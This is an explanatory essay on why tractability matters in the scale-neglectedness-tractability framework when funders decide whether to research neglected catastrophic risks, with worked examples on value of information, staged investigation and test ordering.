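# Why Tractability Matters When Deciding Whether to Research a Neglected Catastrophic Risk

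## What scale, neglectedness and tractability mean

Philanthropic funders sometimes have to decide whether to pay for research on a danger that almost nobody has studied. The usual argument for paying is that the danger could be enormous and hardly anyone works on it, so even a small grant might do a great deal of good. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't require knowing how likely the catastrophe is. But it also leaves out whether anyone could do something about the danger after learning more about it, and it is not obvious how much that omission matters. Charitable grantmakers have a relevant framework that compares problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Because the framework multiplies the three together, money achieves nothing against a problem with no tractability, however large and neglected it is.

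A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or impoverish people on a very large scale, such as a severe pandemic. An existential risk is a threat to the survival of civilisation or to humanity's long-term prospects. An existential risk factor is something that indirectly raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could also cause one directly. A long breakdown in relations between governments might be one, if it left them unable to agree on how to handle a dangerous technology. A cause area, or cause, is a problem broad enough for a funder to build a programme around, such as malaria, lead poisoning or criminal justice reform.

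### Where the criteria come from

In the early 2010s the charity evaluator GiveWell started GiveWell Labs, a project to find new causes to fund. (The project later became Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.) GiveWell's staff guessed that some philanthropists do more good than others mostly because of the causes they choose. In Open Philanthropy's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2012), they complained that donors ask the fewest critical questions when choosing a cause.

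Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, developed the three criteria from about 2013, according to *ITN framework*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness.) His *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, from May 2014, asked three questions about each political cause that GiveWell might take up: how much humanitarian benefit a small, medium or large victory would bring, how likely such a victory was, and how much of the existing advocacy already pushed for the same goals.

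These questions had no units, so nobody could say how much extra tractability would make up for a given shortfall in importance. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the units in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact, adopted his version. The definitions in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* run roughly as follows:

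- Scale, or importance: how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Cancer causes 8% of the world's ill health and malaria 2.7%, so cancer is the larger problem.
- Neglectedness: how few resources already go to the problem.
- Tractability, or solvability: how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve. 80,000 Hours asks what a doubling would achieve.

The word "proportional" makes this notion of tractability different from the everyday one, in which a problem is tractable if a person can make headway on it with reasonable effort. Here the amount of added effort depends on how much work is already being done. Doubling the work on an obscure problem may take one new researcher, while doubling the work on cancer would take tens of billions of dollars a year.

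### How the three multiply

A funder wants to know how much good an extra dollar would do. Write I for the value of solving the whole problem, R for the resources that already go to it, and p(R) for the share of the problem that those resources solve. The good done so far is I · p(R), and a little extra money adds good at the rate

I · dp/dR.

People usually have poor intuitions about dp/dR, the share of a problem that one more dollar solves, since for any large problem it is a minute fraction. They may do better with percentages. A small change in the natural logarithm of R equals the proportional change in R, so d(ln R) = dR/R, and the chain rule gives dp/dR = dp/d(ln R) · 1/R. Hence

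marginal value = I · dp/d(ln R) · 1/R.

Here I is scale, dp/d(ln R) is tractability and 1/R is neglectedness. Michael Plant (2019), in *How should we prioritise among the world's problems?*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, sets out the same product in units, following a definition by the philosopher William MacAskill:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar.

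The percentages cancel, and what remains is the quantity that the funder was after.

An example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose solving a problem would be worth 1,000,000 units of good, in whatever unit the funder chooses, and 1% more resources would solve 0.02% of it. A donor has $100,000 to give.

| Value of solving it all | Share solved by 1% more resources | Already spent | Increase that $100,000 buys | Units gained |
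|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | $10 million | 1% | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | $100 million | 0.1% | 20 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0% | $10 million | 1% | 0 |

With $10 million already in the field, the donation increases funding by 1%, which solves 0.02% of the problem and gains 200 units. With $100 million in the field, the same donation increases funding by only 0.1% and gains 20 units. In the bottom row, the problem is a thousand times larger than in the top row and equally neglected, but the donation gains nothing.

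The problem in the example is hard. If each small proportional increase in resources keeps solving the same share of the problem, doubling resources solves about 1.4% of it. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which announced the quantitative version, suggests that a doubling might reduce the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy and by 1% where it is slow. So a donation can still do a lot of good when tractability is low, if the scale is large enough, but not when tractability is zero.

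80,000 Hours uses scores instead of raw numbers. The scores are logarithmic, with every two points representing a factor of ten, so users add three scores instead of multiplying three numbers. For example, the neglectedness score falls from 8 to 6 when existing spending rises from $10 million to $100 million. Because they are logarithmic, the scores work badly for values of zero. The organisation considers a four-point gap in the total, a factor of a hundred, reasonable grounds for preferring one problem to another, and a gap of three or less a close call. By that standard, the tenfold difference between the first two rows of the table is a close call, since it equals two points.

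But a logarithmic scale can't represent zero solvability, because zero has no logarithm. The lowest solvability score, 0, means that doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of the problem, so scoring a hopeless problem 0 still credits it with some progress. If such a problem also gets the highest scores for scale, 16 (as good as cutting the risk of extinction by 10%), and neglectedness, 12 (one person or nobody working on it), its total is 28. On 80,000 Hours' own conversion table, that means one more person reduces existential risk by 0.001%, when the true reduction is zero. 80,000 Hours advises against putting weight on such absolute figures, and it is reluctant to give very high neglectedness scores, normally assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem. Neither precaution removes the difficulty. When a problem looks huge and neglected, adding the scores hides the fact that one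 of the three factors can cancel the others.

80,000 Hours uses ageing as an example. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, and very few research institutes try to prevent its physical causes. But many scientists believe the problem is very hard to solve, which 80,000 Hours counts as a major reason against working on it now, although its scale and neglectedness might outweigh that.

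### Why neglect matters only when returns diminish

The scale of a problem is a reason to care about it, but neglect by itself is not. Curing a sick child is no more worthwhile because other donors have overlooked her. Neglectedness is in the formula because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so each additional dollar does less good than the one before. If so, a donor does more good by funding problems that few others have funded.

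How fast the returns fall depends on the problem. Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefits should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. To see why, suppose a question might cost anywhere from $1 million to about $1 billion to answer, and nobody knows where in that range the true cost lies. The range contains ten doublings, so it seems fair to give each a 10% chance of containing the answer. Going from $1 million to $2 million then adds a 10% chance of success for $1 million, while going from $512 million to $1,024 million adds the same chance for $512 million. Tractability, the gain per proportional increase in resources, therefore stays constant as the field grows, and only 1/R falls. The table above is built on this assumption, since 1% more resources solved the same share of the problem at both levels of spending.

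This assumption is meant for a funder who knows little about a problem, and one who knows more should drop it. Imagine an aid programme with constant returns, where every $1,000 protects one more household and the millionth household costs no more than the first. A given percentage increase in resources solves more of the problem the larger the programme is, so tractability rises in proportion to R while 1/R falls, and R cancels out of the product. Plant likewise argues that with constant returns a funder needs only the scale of the problem and one estimate of what it costs to solve a given part of it. The number of other donors makes no difference until the problem is fully solved.

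Returns can also rise as more money goes into a problem. Suppose a warning system for some hazard costs $50 million and is useless until complete. A $100,000 donation finishes the system if other donors have already given $49.9 million, but if they have given nothing, it achieves nothing unless somebody supplies the rest. Because of this threshold, the more crowded project is a much better buy. Fixed costs have a similar effect, as when a new field has to train its first specialists and build its first data set before anyone can produce a useful result. *ITN framework* reports that, for such cases, MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have replaced neglectedness with a factor called leverage, which describes how existing work raises or lowers the value of additional work.

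80,000 Hours says that diminishing returns are the norm, and that rising returns are more likely inside a single organisation than across a whole problem. Emily Oehlsen's *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024), which describes how Open Philanthropy chooses its causes in global health, also treats diminishing returns as the usual case. This is probably right for established fields, where donors can fund the best known opportunities first. It is much less clear for a danger that nobody has studied, because nobody has yet found the cheap opportunities that early money is supposed to fund.

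If no resources go to a problem, R is zero, so 1/R is undefined and a percentage increase in resources has no meaning. The formula therefore fails if "nobody works on this" is taken literally. The sensible remedy is to count more carefully, because much effort on a problem is indirect. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress against ageing has probably come from general biomedical research, which is much larger than the research aimed at ageing itself. The organisation leaves indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and corrects for it under tractability, because other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches. A funder who leaves out indirect effort without making that correction will overrate the problem, as will one who measures scale broadly (all of global health) and neglectedness narrowly (a single disease in a single country).

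### Judging tractability

Scale and neglectedness concern things people can, at least in principle, look up or measure. Tractability is a forecast, and the organisations that use the framework agree that it is the hardest of the three to assess. Oehlsen reports that many potential causes fall in a vague middle range where her colleagues can hardly tell them apart. Karnofsky thought he could recognise unusually tractable causes, where an opportunity for change was emerging, and unusually intractable ones, where a crowded field was stuck in a stalemate. He put everything else in between.

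To assess tractability, 80,000 Hours looks for specific things that somebody could do. It asks whether any interventions have rigorous evidence behind them or are unproven but cheap to test, whether work in a related field has a good track record, and whether there is a long shot that would solve much of the problem if it succeeded. The organisation goes by expected value, so it counts a 10% chance of solving an entire problem the same as a certain reduction of 10%. A problem can therefore be tractable despite long odds, as long as there is an identifiable route to success with some chance of working.

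Because tractability is hard to forecast, there is some support for judging causes by scale and neglectedness alone. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, points out that one cause can easily be 300 times larger than another, while saying that it is 100 times less tractable is a very strong claim. Anyone who makes that claim must think that the other cause is unusually tractable, that returns depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern, or that the larger cause has no feasible plan. If Kwa is right, differences in scale will usually outweigh differences in tractability. But many of the dangers for which people want exploratory research may fall under the exception for problems without a feasible plan, since people who already had a plan would probably be seeking money to carry it out.

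Coefficient Giving has moved in a similar direction from experience. In the current version of *Strategic Cause Selection*, its page on choosing causes, the funder reports that it now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, because a field that looks hopeless in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. It cites its early support for the American movement to allow more housing, which has since won major reforms in New York and California. But the funder chose this example from among its own successes, and everyone could see from the start which housing laws would have to change. The example is therefore weaker evidence about a danger for which nobody can name anything that would have to change.

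The funder still asks the question. It begins with a shallow investigation, a short study of a cause based on background reading and interviews with experts. Staff ask what the problem is (scale), what could be done about it (tractability) and who else is working on it (neglectedness). Only causes that still look promising go on to a fuller literature review and a draft strategy.

Research can fail to be useful in two ways. A study may not answer its question, or it may answer the question without giving anyone a way to act. Research tractability is the likelihood that a study answers its question well enough to change a decision. It can be high even when the tractability of the problem is low. For example, astronomers might establish precisely the odds of a disaster that no one could prevent or prepare for.

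### Objections and replies

The criteria overlap in ordinary speech, so a single fact can count three times. If nobody works on a danger, it scores well on neglectedness. It may also score well on scale, because no work has reduced the danger, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the obvious ideas. On a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, counting a two-point fact three times adds six points and turns a tenfold advantage into a thousandfold one. 80,000 Hours admits that informal use of the framework can lead to double counting, and Karnofsky noticed early on that he could not assess tractability separately from crowdedness.

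The quantitative definitions are meant to fix this, and in theory they do. If tractability means the share of a problem solved per proportional increase in resources, and returns are logarithmic, then the number of people already at work affects only 1/R. In practice, the user has to compare each problem's tractability with that of equally neglected problems. People who score problems quickly in their heads are unlikely to do this every time.

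A more serious complaint is that the framework encourages people to put too much weight on neglect. Other funders may have stayed away for a good reason, most commonly that they saw no way to make progress. Plant, discussing his chapter with readers, observed that a problem can be large and neglected because it is intractable. If so, the factors are not independent, and learning that a problem is neglected should lower one's estimate of its tractability while raising its score for neglectedness. These effects move the problem's priority in opposite directions, and there is no general reason to expect the favourable one to be larger.

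80,000 Hours acknowledges that neglect is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, but argues that bad reasons are common because society is far from efficient at doing good. Lead poisoning is an example. Oehlsen cites an estimate that lead exposure kills about 900,000 people a year, slightly more than HIV/AIDS, while philanthropic spending on it is $10 million to $15 million. Over 95% of the burden falls outside high-income countries, which explains much of the neglect without assuming that the problem is intractable. Oehlsen bases her case for tractability on results in Bangladesh, not on the low spending. Researchers and the government there tested turmeric in the markets, pressed suppliers to comply and fined offenders, and the share of samples contaminated with lead fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. A funder can hardly get this kind of evidence for a catastrophe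 that has never happened.

Other critics question the need for three factors. A funder ultimately cares about the good done by the next dollar, and anyone who knew all three numbers would already know that. Where a direct estimate exists, such as a malaria programme's cost per year of healthy life, it seems better to use that alone. 80,000 Hours calls the direct approach sensible where the data exist, and Oehlsen describes the criteria as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness in areas where estimating it directly is too difficult or error-prone. John Halstead, whose critique prompted Plant to publish his chapter, would go further and treat neglectedness as just one of the things that determine tractability. Plant keeps all three factors because, with diminishing returns, a funder has to know both the shape of the returns curve and the point on it that existing spending has reached.

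Direct estimates are rarely practical for an unstudied danger. 80,000 Hours finds them extremely hard to make for political advocacy, original research and fields with no known interventions, and a little-studied catastrophe usually falls under at least two of these. The framework of scale, neglectedness and tractability is therefore most useful when the least is known, and tractability is the factor with the least evidence behind it.

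I think Plant's own criticism is more fundamental than any of these, because it concerns what it could mean to judge a problem as a whole.

A cause is a problem, an intervention is a solution to it, and money always goes to a particular solution. Michael Dickens wrote in 2016 that the framework assesses problems, not solutions. Plant doubts that problems can be assessed separately from solutions. To estimate tractability, a funder must have a solution in mind, and since the aim is to do the most good, it should be the best one known. "Poverty is a higher priority than climate change" is then shorthand for a claim about the best known solutions to each.

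Plant makes an exception when something is true of all the solutions to a problem. A funder can then judge the problem as a whole, and a single factor is enough to rule it out. The problem may be unsolvable by any means. Plant's example is gun control in the United States, where he thinks the opposition is too strong for any political effort to succeed. Other people may be certain to solve the problem anyway, as when someone is already pulling the drowning child out of the pond. Or it may be too small to matter next to the alternatives, like saving one rare species of beetle. For the remaining problems, the funder needs to roughly compare the best solutions and then do an explicit calculation.

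Very small scale can rule out a problem before anyone considers its solutions. But very large scale and extreme neglect, even together, are not enough to justify working on a problem, because someone still has to identify something to do about it and guess how well that would work.

Plant also warns funders against being too quick to call a problem hopeless. An estimate of tractability is only as good as the list of solutions it is based on, and that list will be short for a danger that few people have studied. Plant compares causes to buckets that a funder searches for something valuable. A funder who finds nothing in a bucket throws it away, and the method then discourages anyone from looking in it again.

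## Deciding to fund research without an estimate of absolute risk

Funders usually have to decide whether to research a danger before anyone knows its absolute risk, the probability that it will cause a catastrophe over a stated period. For most unstudied dangers, no defensible estimate exists, and producing one could take longer than all the other research. Funders can still choose between two problems without one, because they only need to know how the problems compare.

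### What a comparison needs

An extra dollar does good in proportion to scale × tractability / resources. Dividing the result for a problem B by the result for a problem A gives

value of work on B / value of work on A = (scale of B / scale of A) × (tractability of B / tractability of A) × (resources on A / resources on B).

Scale here means the probability of a catastrophe times the damage it would do. If catastrophe B is a tenth as likely as catastrophe A and equally destructive, the ratio of B's scale to A's is one tenth whether A has a 10% or a 0.01% chance of happening this century, because the absolute risk cancels.

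Suppose problem B has a tenth of problem A's scale and a twentieth of its resources. Scale and resources together favour B by a factor of two (1/10 × 20), so B is the better use of money only if it is more than half as tractable as A. At a hundredth of A's scale, the factor falls to 0.2, and B has to be more than five times as tractable. Comparing scale and neglect is therefore not enough to decide which problem to fund. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) accept this in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. Without estimating the risk of great power war, they ask whether smaller wars come within a factor of ten of it in importance, and then call for, at a minimum, further work on tractability.

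Comparing A with B cannot show that either is a better use of money than a third option. Suppose A has a 1% chance of happening in the next decade, and $1 million would prevent 1,000 expected deaths if spent on A and 2,000 if spent on B, while a health programme would save 200 lives for the same sum. If A's probability were instead 0.01%, and B's were lower by the same factor, the figures for A and B would fall to 10 and 20. B would still be twice as good as A, but the health programme would be ten times better than B. A donor who is free to fund anything has to consider this, but a fund restricted to preventing war can ignore it. Finding that the world neglects B relative to A also doesn't show that B needs more money, because A might be getting too much.

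Multiplying averages can also mislead when the factors are correlated. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a box that holds one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One puzzle pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved within an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about a half, which suggests that an hour's attempt is worth about $250. (The essay misplaces a decimal point and has $2,500.) The attempt is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the nearly unsolvable puzzle. Catastrophes may have the same structure. Wars that escalate within hours could be both the most destructive and the ones that leave the least time to intervene. A funder who multiplied the average scale of wars by their average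 tractability would then overestimate the value of the work.

### What a study is worth

If nobody knows how tractable B is, a study might reveal it. The value of information is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision-maker learns something first. An invented example shows how to calculate this value.

A funder has $10 million to spend on A or B. Spending it on A yields 10 units of good. Spending it on B yields 30 units if B is tractable and 2 if it isn't, and the funder thinks B has a 20% chance of being tractable. B's average yield is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 units, so without more information the funder chooses A.

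Now suppose a study could establish for certain whether B is tractable. If it is, which has a 20% chance, the funder switches to B and gets 30 units. Otherwise the funder stays with A and gets 10. The expected yield is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 units, a gain of 4. Because the money for the study comes out of the same budget, the study is worth at most the amount that would bring the expected yield back down to 10. If yields shrink in proportion to the money left over, that is $10 million × (1 − 10/14), or about $2.9 million.

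Health economists use the same reasoning to decide which trials to pay for. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide to the evidence that new medical tests need, calculates the ceiling by multiplying the chance that the present decision is wrong by the loss if it is wrong. In the example, A has a 20% chance of being the wrong choice, and choosing it would then forgo 20 units, so the ceiling is again 4 units. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the value of learning everything (perfect information), of learning one unknown exactly (partial perfect information) and of collecting a particular data set (sample information). The $2.9 million is a value of partial perfect information because the study settles only B's tractability.

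The ceiling depends heavily on how likely B was to be tractable before the study began.

| Chance that B is tractable | B's average yield | Best yield without a study | Yield with a perfect study | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.56 | 10 | 10.4 | $0.38 million |
| 20% | 7.6 | 10 | 14 | $2.86 million |
| 30% | 10.4 | 10.4 | 16 | $3.5 million |
| 90% | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28 | $0.29 million |

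After paying for the study, the funder would almost certainly fund A anyway if the chance were 2%, and B anyway if it were 90%. Information is worth most near the point where the two options look equally good, which here is a chance of about 29%. Saying only that B "might be tractable" therefore doesn't establish whether the study is worth $3 million or a tenth of that.

Absolute risk cancels out of these calculations too. If every yield in the example were a thousand times smaller, the study would still be worth $2.9 million of the budget, as long as the money had to go to A or B. But if there were also a third option that yielded 40 units for certain, the study would be worthless, because even the best possible finding about B would leave the third option ahead.

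Much exploratory research aims to measure a danger's scale rather than its tractability, but its value also depends on tractability. If there is a 20% chance that B is tractable, B overtakes A when the danger turns out to be 1.3 times as large as the funder assumed, whereas with a 2% chance the danger would have to be 3.9 times as large. If work on B could achieve nothing, no discovery about the danger's scale would lead the funder to move money to it, though the discovery might still help others, such as a government planning for the aftermath.

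### Studies that fail, and findings that nobody uses

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not B is tractable. The probability that it reports B to be tractable is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%, and half of those reports are wrong. After a favourable report, the funder puts the chance that B is tractable at 50%, so B's expected yield is 16 units and the funder switches to B. After an unfavourable report, the funder stays with A. The expected yield with the study is 0.32 × 16 + 0.68 × 10 = 11.9 units, and the study is worth at most $1.6 million, a little over half as much as a perfect study.

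A study that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing here, because the funder would choose A whatever the result. Even a favourable report would raise the chance that B is tractable from 20% to only 27%, and B's average yield to 9.6 units, still below A's 10. In this example, a study has to be right about 62% of the time before it can change the decision.

That accuracy is one measure of research tractability, and the level a study needs depends on the problem. If B had only a 2% chance of being tractable, a study that was right 80% of the time would also be worthless, because most of its favourable reports would be wrong. The study would need to be right more than 95% of the time. The less likely a problem seems to be tractable before the study, the more accurate the study has to be, and research on events that have never happened is rarely accurate enough.

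A study also helps only if someone acts on its findings. A funder who controls the $10 million almost certainly will. But if the money belongs to a government that would follow a favourable finding only half the time, the perfect study gains 2 units instead of 4, and the most worth paying for it falls from $2.9 million to $1.7 million.

*Setting Research Priorities in Global Health* (Woods, Rothery and colleagues, 2018) advises research funders to begin by naming the decisions a study could influence, such as a choice between two ways of offering HIV tests, and the people those decisions affect. Funders should then estimate the benefit of better decisions and compare it with the health the research money could have bought if spent on care. Applied to catastrophic risk, the first step would rule out many proposals, such as those justified only by the claim that "policymakers would benefit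 from knowing more", which names neither a decision nor anyone who makes it.

Their method can also raise a study's estimated value. Because anyone can use published findings, Woods and colleagues add up the benefits across every population and decision that the results could inform. If ten funders each had $10 million to spend on A or B, and all would follow the evidence, the perfect study would gain 40 units. A study that no single funder could justify may still be worth funding jointly. However, Woods and colleagues limit their method to research that should affect health within 10 to 20 years, and they can often identify a health service that is already making the decision. Research on an unstudied catastrophe usually has neither an expected benefit that soon nor an existing decision to inform.

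### Investigating in stages

Funders can lose less through ignorance by funding research in stages. In the earlier case where B has a 2% chance of being tractable, if the perfect study costs $1 million, paying for it all at once would be a mistake. The remaining $9 million would yield 10.4 × 0.9 = 9.4 units on average, less than the 10 units from funding A without any study.

Now suppose the funder begins with a $50,000 shallow investigation, which has a 10% chance of raising the estimate for B to 20% and a 90% chance of ruling B out. (The average is still 2%, as it must be if that was the funder's actual estimate.) If B is ruled out, the funder puts the remaining $9.95 million into A and gets 9.95 units. If the estimate rises to 20%, the funder buys the full study, has $8.95 million left, and can expect 14 × 0.895 = 12.5 units. The average over both cases is 10.2 units. The full study, which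 wasn't worth buying at the outset, becomes worth buying in the one case in ten where the shallow investigation raises the estimate.

A cause has to pass several tests before it deserves a research programme, and failing any one of them ends the inquiry. Operations researchers call choosing the order of such tests a sequential testing problem, and they have an exact solution for the simplest version. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the field, says that the test with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of failure should come first, and the rest should follow in increasing order of that ratio. According to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), several researchers arrived at this rule independently during the 1960s.

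Two tests are enough to show why it works. Let test 1 cost c₁ and fail with probability q₁, and let test 2 cost c₂ and fail with probability q₂. Running test 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ on average, because test 2 is needed only if test 1 succeeds. Running test 2 first costs c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁ on average. Running test 1 first is therefore cheaper on average exactly when c₁/q₁ is smaller than c₂/q₂.

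Suppose a study of a danger's scale costs $60,000 and 40% of candidates fail it, while a study of tractability costs $40,000 and 60% fail. The ratios of cost to failure rate are $150,000 and about $67,000, so tractability should come first. That order costs an average of $64,000 per candidate, compared with $84,000 for the reverse order. But if a proper study of tractability costs $200,000, its ratio rises to about $333,000 and it should come last.

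Both versions are realistic, because "checking tractability" can involve very different amounts of work. Asking a dozen specialists whether they can name anything worth trying takes little work and will rule out many candidates. Designing an intervention, costing it and estimating its effect takes far more. Two checks therefore seem sensible, a rough one at the start and a thorough one at the end, with the work on scale in between. A funder may also stop early, as Open Philanthropy did over doubts about the tractability of civil wars.

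The rule assumes that the tests are independent, never wrong, and can be done in any order. Tractability tests don't fit any of these assumptions well. People can't list remedies for a danger until they understand roughly how it arises, so some work on causes has to come first. A rough check will also wrongly judge a danger intractable more often than it wrongly judges one tractable, because a remedy may exist even if specialists can't think of one in an interview. A funder who checks tractability first should therefore make that check easy to pass.

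### How widely tractability varies

All these calculations need a figure for tractability, which is hard to come by when nobody knows how difficult a problem is. Cotton-Barratt's assumption that each doubling of resources is equally likely to bring success supplies one from very little information. Suppose work on a problem achieves nothing until the problem is completely solved, and let x be the lowest plausible cost of solving it and y the highest. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). If z has already gone into the problem without success, the next dollar solves it with probability

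1 / (z × ln(y/z)).

He intends the model for questions that need answering only once, and thinks it may also apply to attempts at systemic change such as political lobbying.

Cotton-Barratt turned this probability into an estimate of cost-effectiveness. Let B be the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z the spending so far, and p the probability that spending up to y would solve the problem. The value of an extra dollar is then B × p / (z × ln(y/z)), which separates into scale (B), neglectedness (1/z) and tractability (p/ln(y/z)). Because of the logarithm, tractability depends only weakly on how hard the problem might be. If the solution might take up to ten times the spending so far, ln(y/z) is 2.3, and if it might take up to a million times as much, ln(y/z) is 13.8. Making the worst case a hundred thousand times more expensive therefore divides the value of the work by only six,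 provided p stays the same.

He illustrates this with nuclear fusion, using a version of the formula that replaces past spending with current annual spending. He assumes that research receives $5 billion a year, that success would bring an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and that there is a 50% chance of success before resources grow a hundredfold. Under these assumptions, each extra dollar returns about $22 to society. The inputs are rough guesses, and he presents the result as a reason to do a more careful calculation.

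A funder can't do the same calculation for a catastrophe without an estimate of absolute risk, because B, the benefit of having protection a year sooner, is the probability of the catastrophe in that year times the damage. Cotton-Barratt's model can supply a tractability figure for comparing two dangers, but not a return per dollar on either.

The model is less encouraging when others are also working on the problem. Suppose others will spend 80 units of effort, a funder can add 30, and the best guess of the difficulty is 100. If that guess is right, the funder makes the difference. But if the difficulty could lie anywhere from 1 to 10,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it falls between 80 and 110 is ln(110/80)/ln(10,000), or about 3.5%. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* concludes that people working on all-or-nothing problems should usually expect not to make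 the difference, but that the small chance of doing so may justify the effort.

Kwa's claim that most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability, from ten times less to ten times more tractable than a baseline, rests on the same logarithmic pattern. His baseline is a problem where doubling the resources gives a 10% chance of a solution. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling would give 1%, so reaching 10% would take about ten doublings, or a thousand times the resources. He thinks most problems that can be solved in theory are easier than that. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and people rarely leave such opportunities unused if the problem is also large and neglected.

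If Kwa is right, a combined advantage of more than a hundredfold in scale and neglect settles a comparison without any study of tractability. A smaller advantage does not, because a difference in tractability could reverse it. In the comparison of A and B, scale and neglect favoured B by a factor of two in one case and A by a factor of five in the other, so with a hundredfold range in tractability, either problem could win in both cases. The value-of-information example depended on the difference between 30 units and 2, which is only fifteenfold. A hundredfold range is small compared with the difference in scale between a rare disease and human extinction, which is a factor of many thousands, but large compared with the differences between kinds of war.

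The range also depends on which problems are in the sample. Kwa is describing problems that people spend time analysing, which tend to be ones on which they can imagine progress. Dangers that nobody has examined haven't been selected in this way, so they still include the hopeless cases. The logarithmic pattern itself doesn't hold if a large part of the cost is predictable, as with the warning system that was useless until complete.

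Cotton-Barratt himself lists two reasons tractability might be very low. The problem may be impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, so that p is close to zero. Or it may be certain to take a very long time, like sending people to other stars, so that present spending lies below the range where success is plausible. The reassuring logarithmic result applies only to problems that might turn out to be easy. For an unstudied danger, a first study would often have to establish whether the problem belongs in that class.

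### Whether early judgements kill new fields

One objection to letting a low estimate of tractability stop research is that research is how people discover what can be done. A funder who insists on seeing options first will only fund fields that already exist. Germ theory came before antiseptics, and a surgeon in 1850 would have rated the tractability of infection very low.

Since Charles Sanders Peirce proposed an "economy of research" in the nineteenth century, philosophers of science have asked how to judge a line of research before its results are in. *Scientific Promise* (2026) describes the idea that, because scientists can think of far more projects than they can pursue, they should pursue those with the largest return on investment. It also raises doubts about whether anyone can express the gains from research in the same units as its costs, especially in foundational work. Some of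 the gains are indirect, such as new data and newly trained staff. The first grant in an empty field may pay for a data set and two or three specialists even if its main finding is that nobody knows what to do, so a funder who counts only that finding undervalues the grant.

Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, gives a formal reason not to give up too quickly. In his model, a solver can spend resources to think up new approaches, each either valid or flawed, and then divides effort among them. A flawed approach never works, while a valid one eventually does, sooner if the problem is easier. The solver doesn't know which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is, so an approach that hasn't worked for a while may be flawed, or it may be valid and need more time because the problem is hard.

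If the solver knew the difficulty, there would never be any benefit in returning to an abandoned approach. When the difficulty is unknown, the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. As failures accumulate, the solver comes to believe that the problem is hard. Even a valid approach takes a long time on a hard problem, so the early failure of the first approach is weaker evidence against it than it first seemed. By analogy, a funder should treat an unsuccessful first study as weak evidence about any particular remedy and be willing to look again. But the model is about how to keep working on a problem, since Wu's solver has only one and no better use for the effort. A funder with a hundred other candidates mostly needs to know when to switch to another problem.

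A funder with fifty unstudied dangers and money for five studies has to choose, and Cotton-Barratt observes that people who make such decisions implicitly judge the chances of success. Declining to estimate tractability amounts to treating all fifty dangers as equally tractable. *Scientific Promise* points out that rough comparisons often suffice, since a funder choosing between two projects of similar cost needs to know only which has the higher expected gain.

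An estimate can also account for what research might reveal. The 20% in the example above can be the chance that a study finds a workable remedy nobody has thought of yet. A proponent of a new field who can't name a remedy today may still argue for 20%, perhaps because researchers studying a related danger found several within a few years. But the proponent can't reasonably decline to give a figure, because a funder would spend up to $2.9 million on a study at 20% and under $0.4 million at 2%.

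The complaint does identify a real bias. A funder who is too optimistic about a danger will find out when the study disappoints, but one who is too pessimistic never funds the study, so nobody discovers the mistake. Because mistaken rejections go unnoticed, funders have good reason to spend a little on candidates that look poor and to reconsider rejected ones from time to time. Coefficient Giving's experience with housing reform suggests the same.

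A funder who starts out too optimistic will correct the mistake only by stopping when the results are bad. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a polemic on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that early grants for forecasting research made sense because the payoff could have been huge, but complains that funders kept spending tens of millions of dollars a year after the payoff failed to appear. The essay blames the movement's culture, which is hard to test. But the general worry is sound, because a new field soon acquires staff and conferences that depend on the next grant. A funder can guard against this by writing down, before the first grant, which results would end the programme.

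### A dispute that turns on tractability

In March 2025, during the *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of human extinction or by improving the futures in which humanity survives. In *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, David Manheim (2025) granted that improving those futures is important and even more neglected than reducing extinction risk, but rejected that goal on tractability grounds alone.

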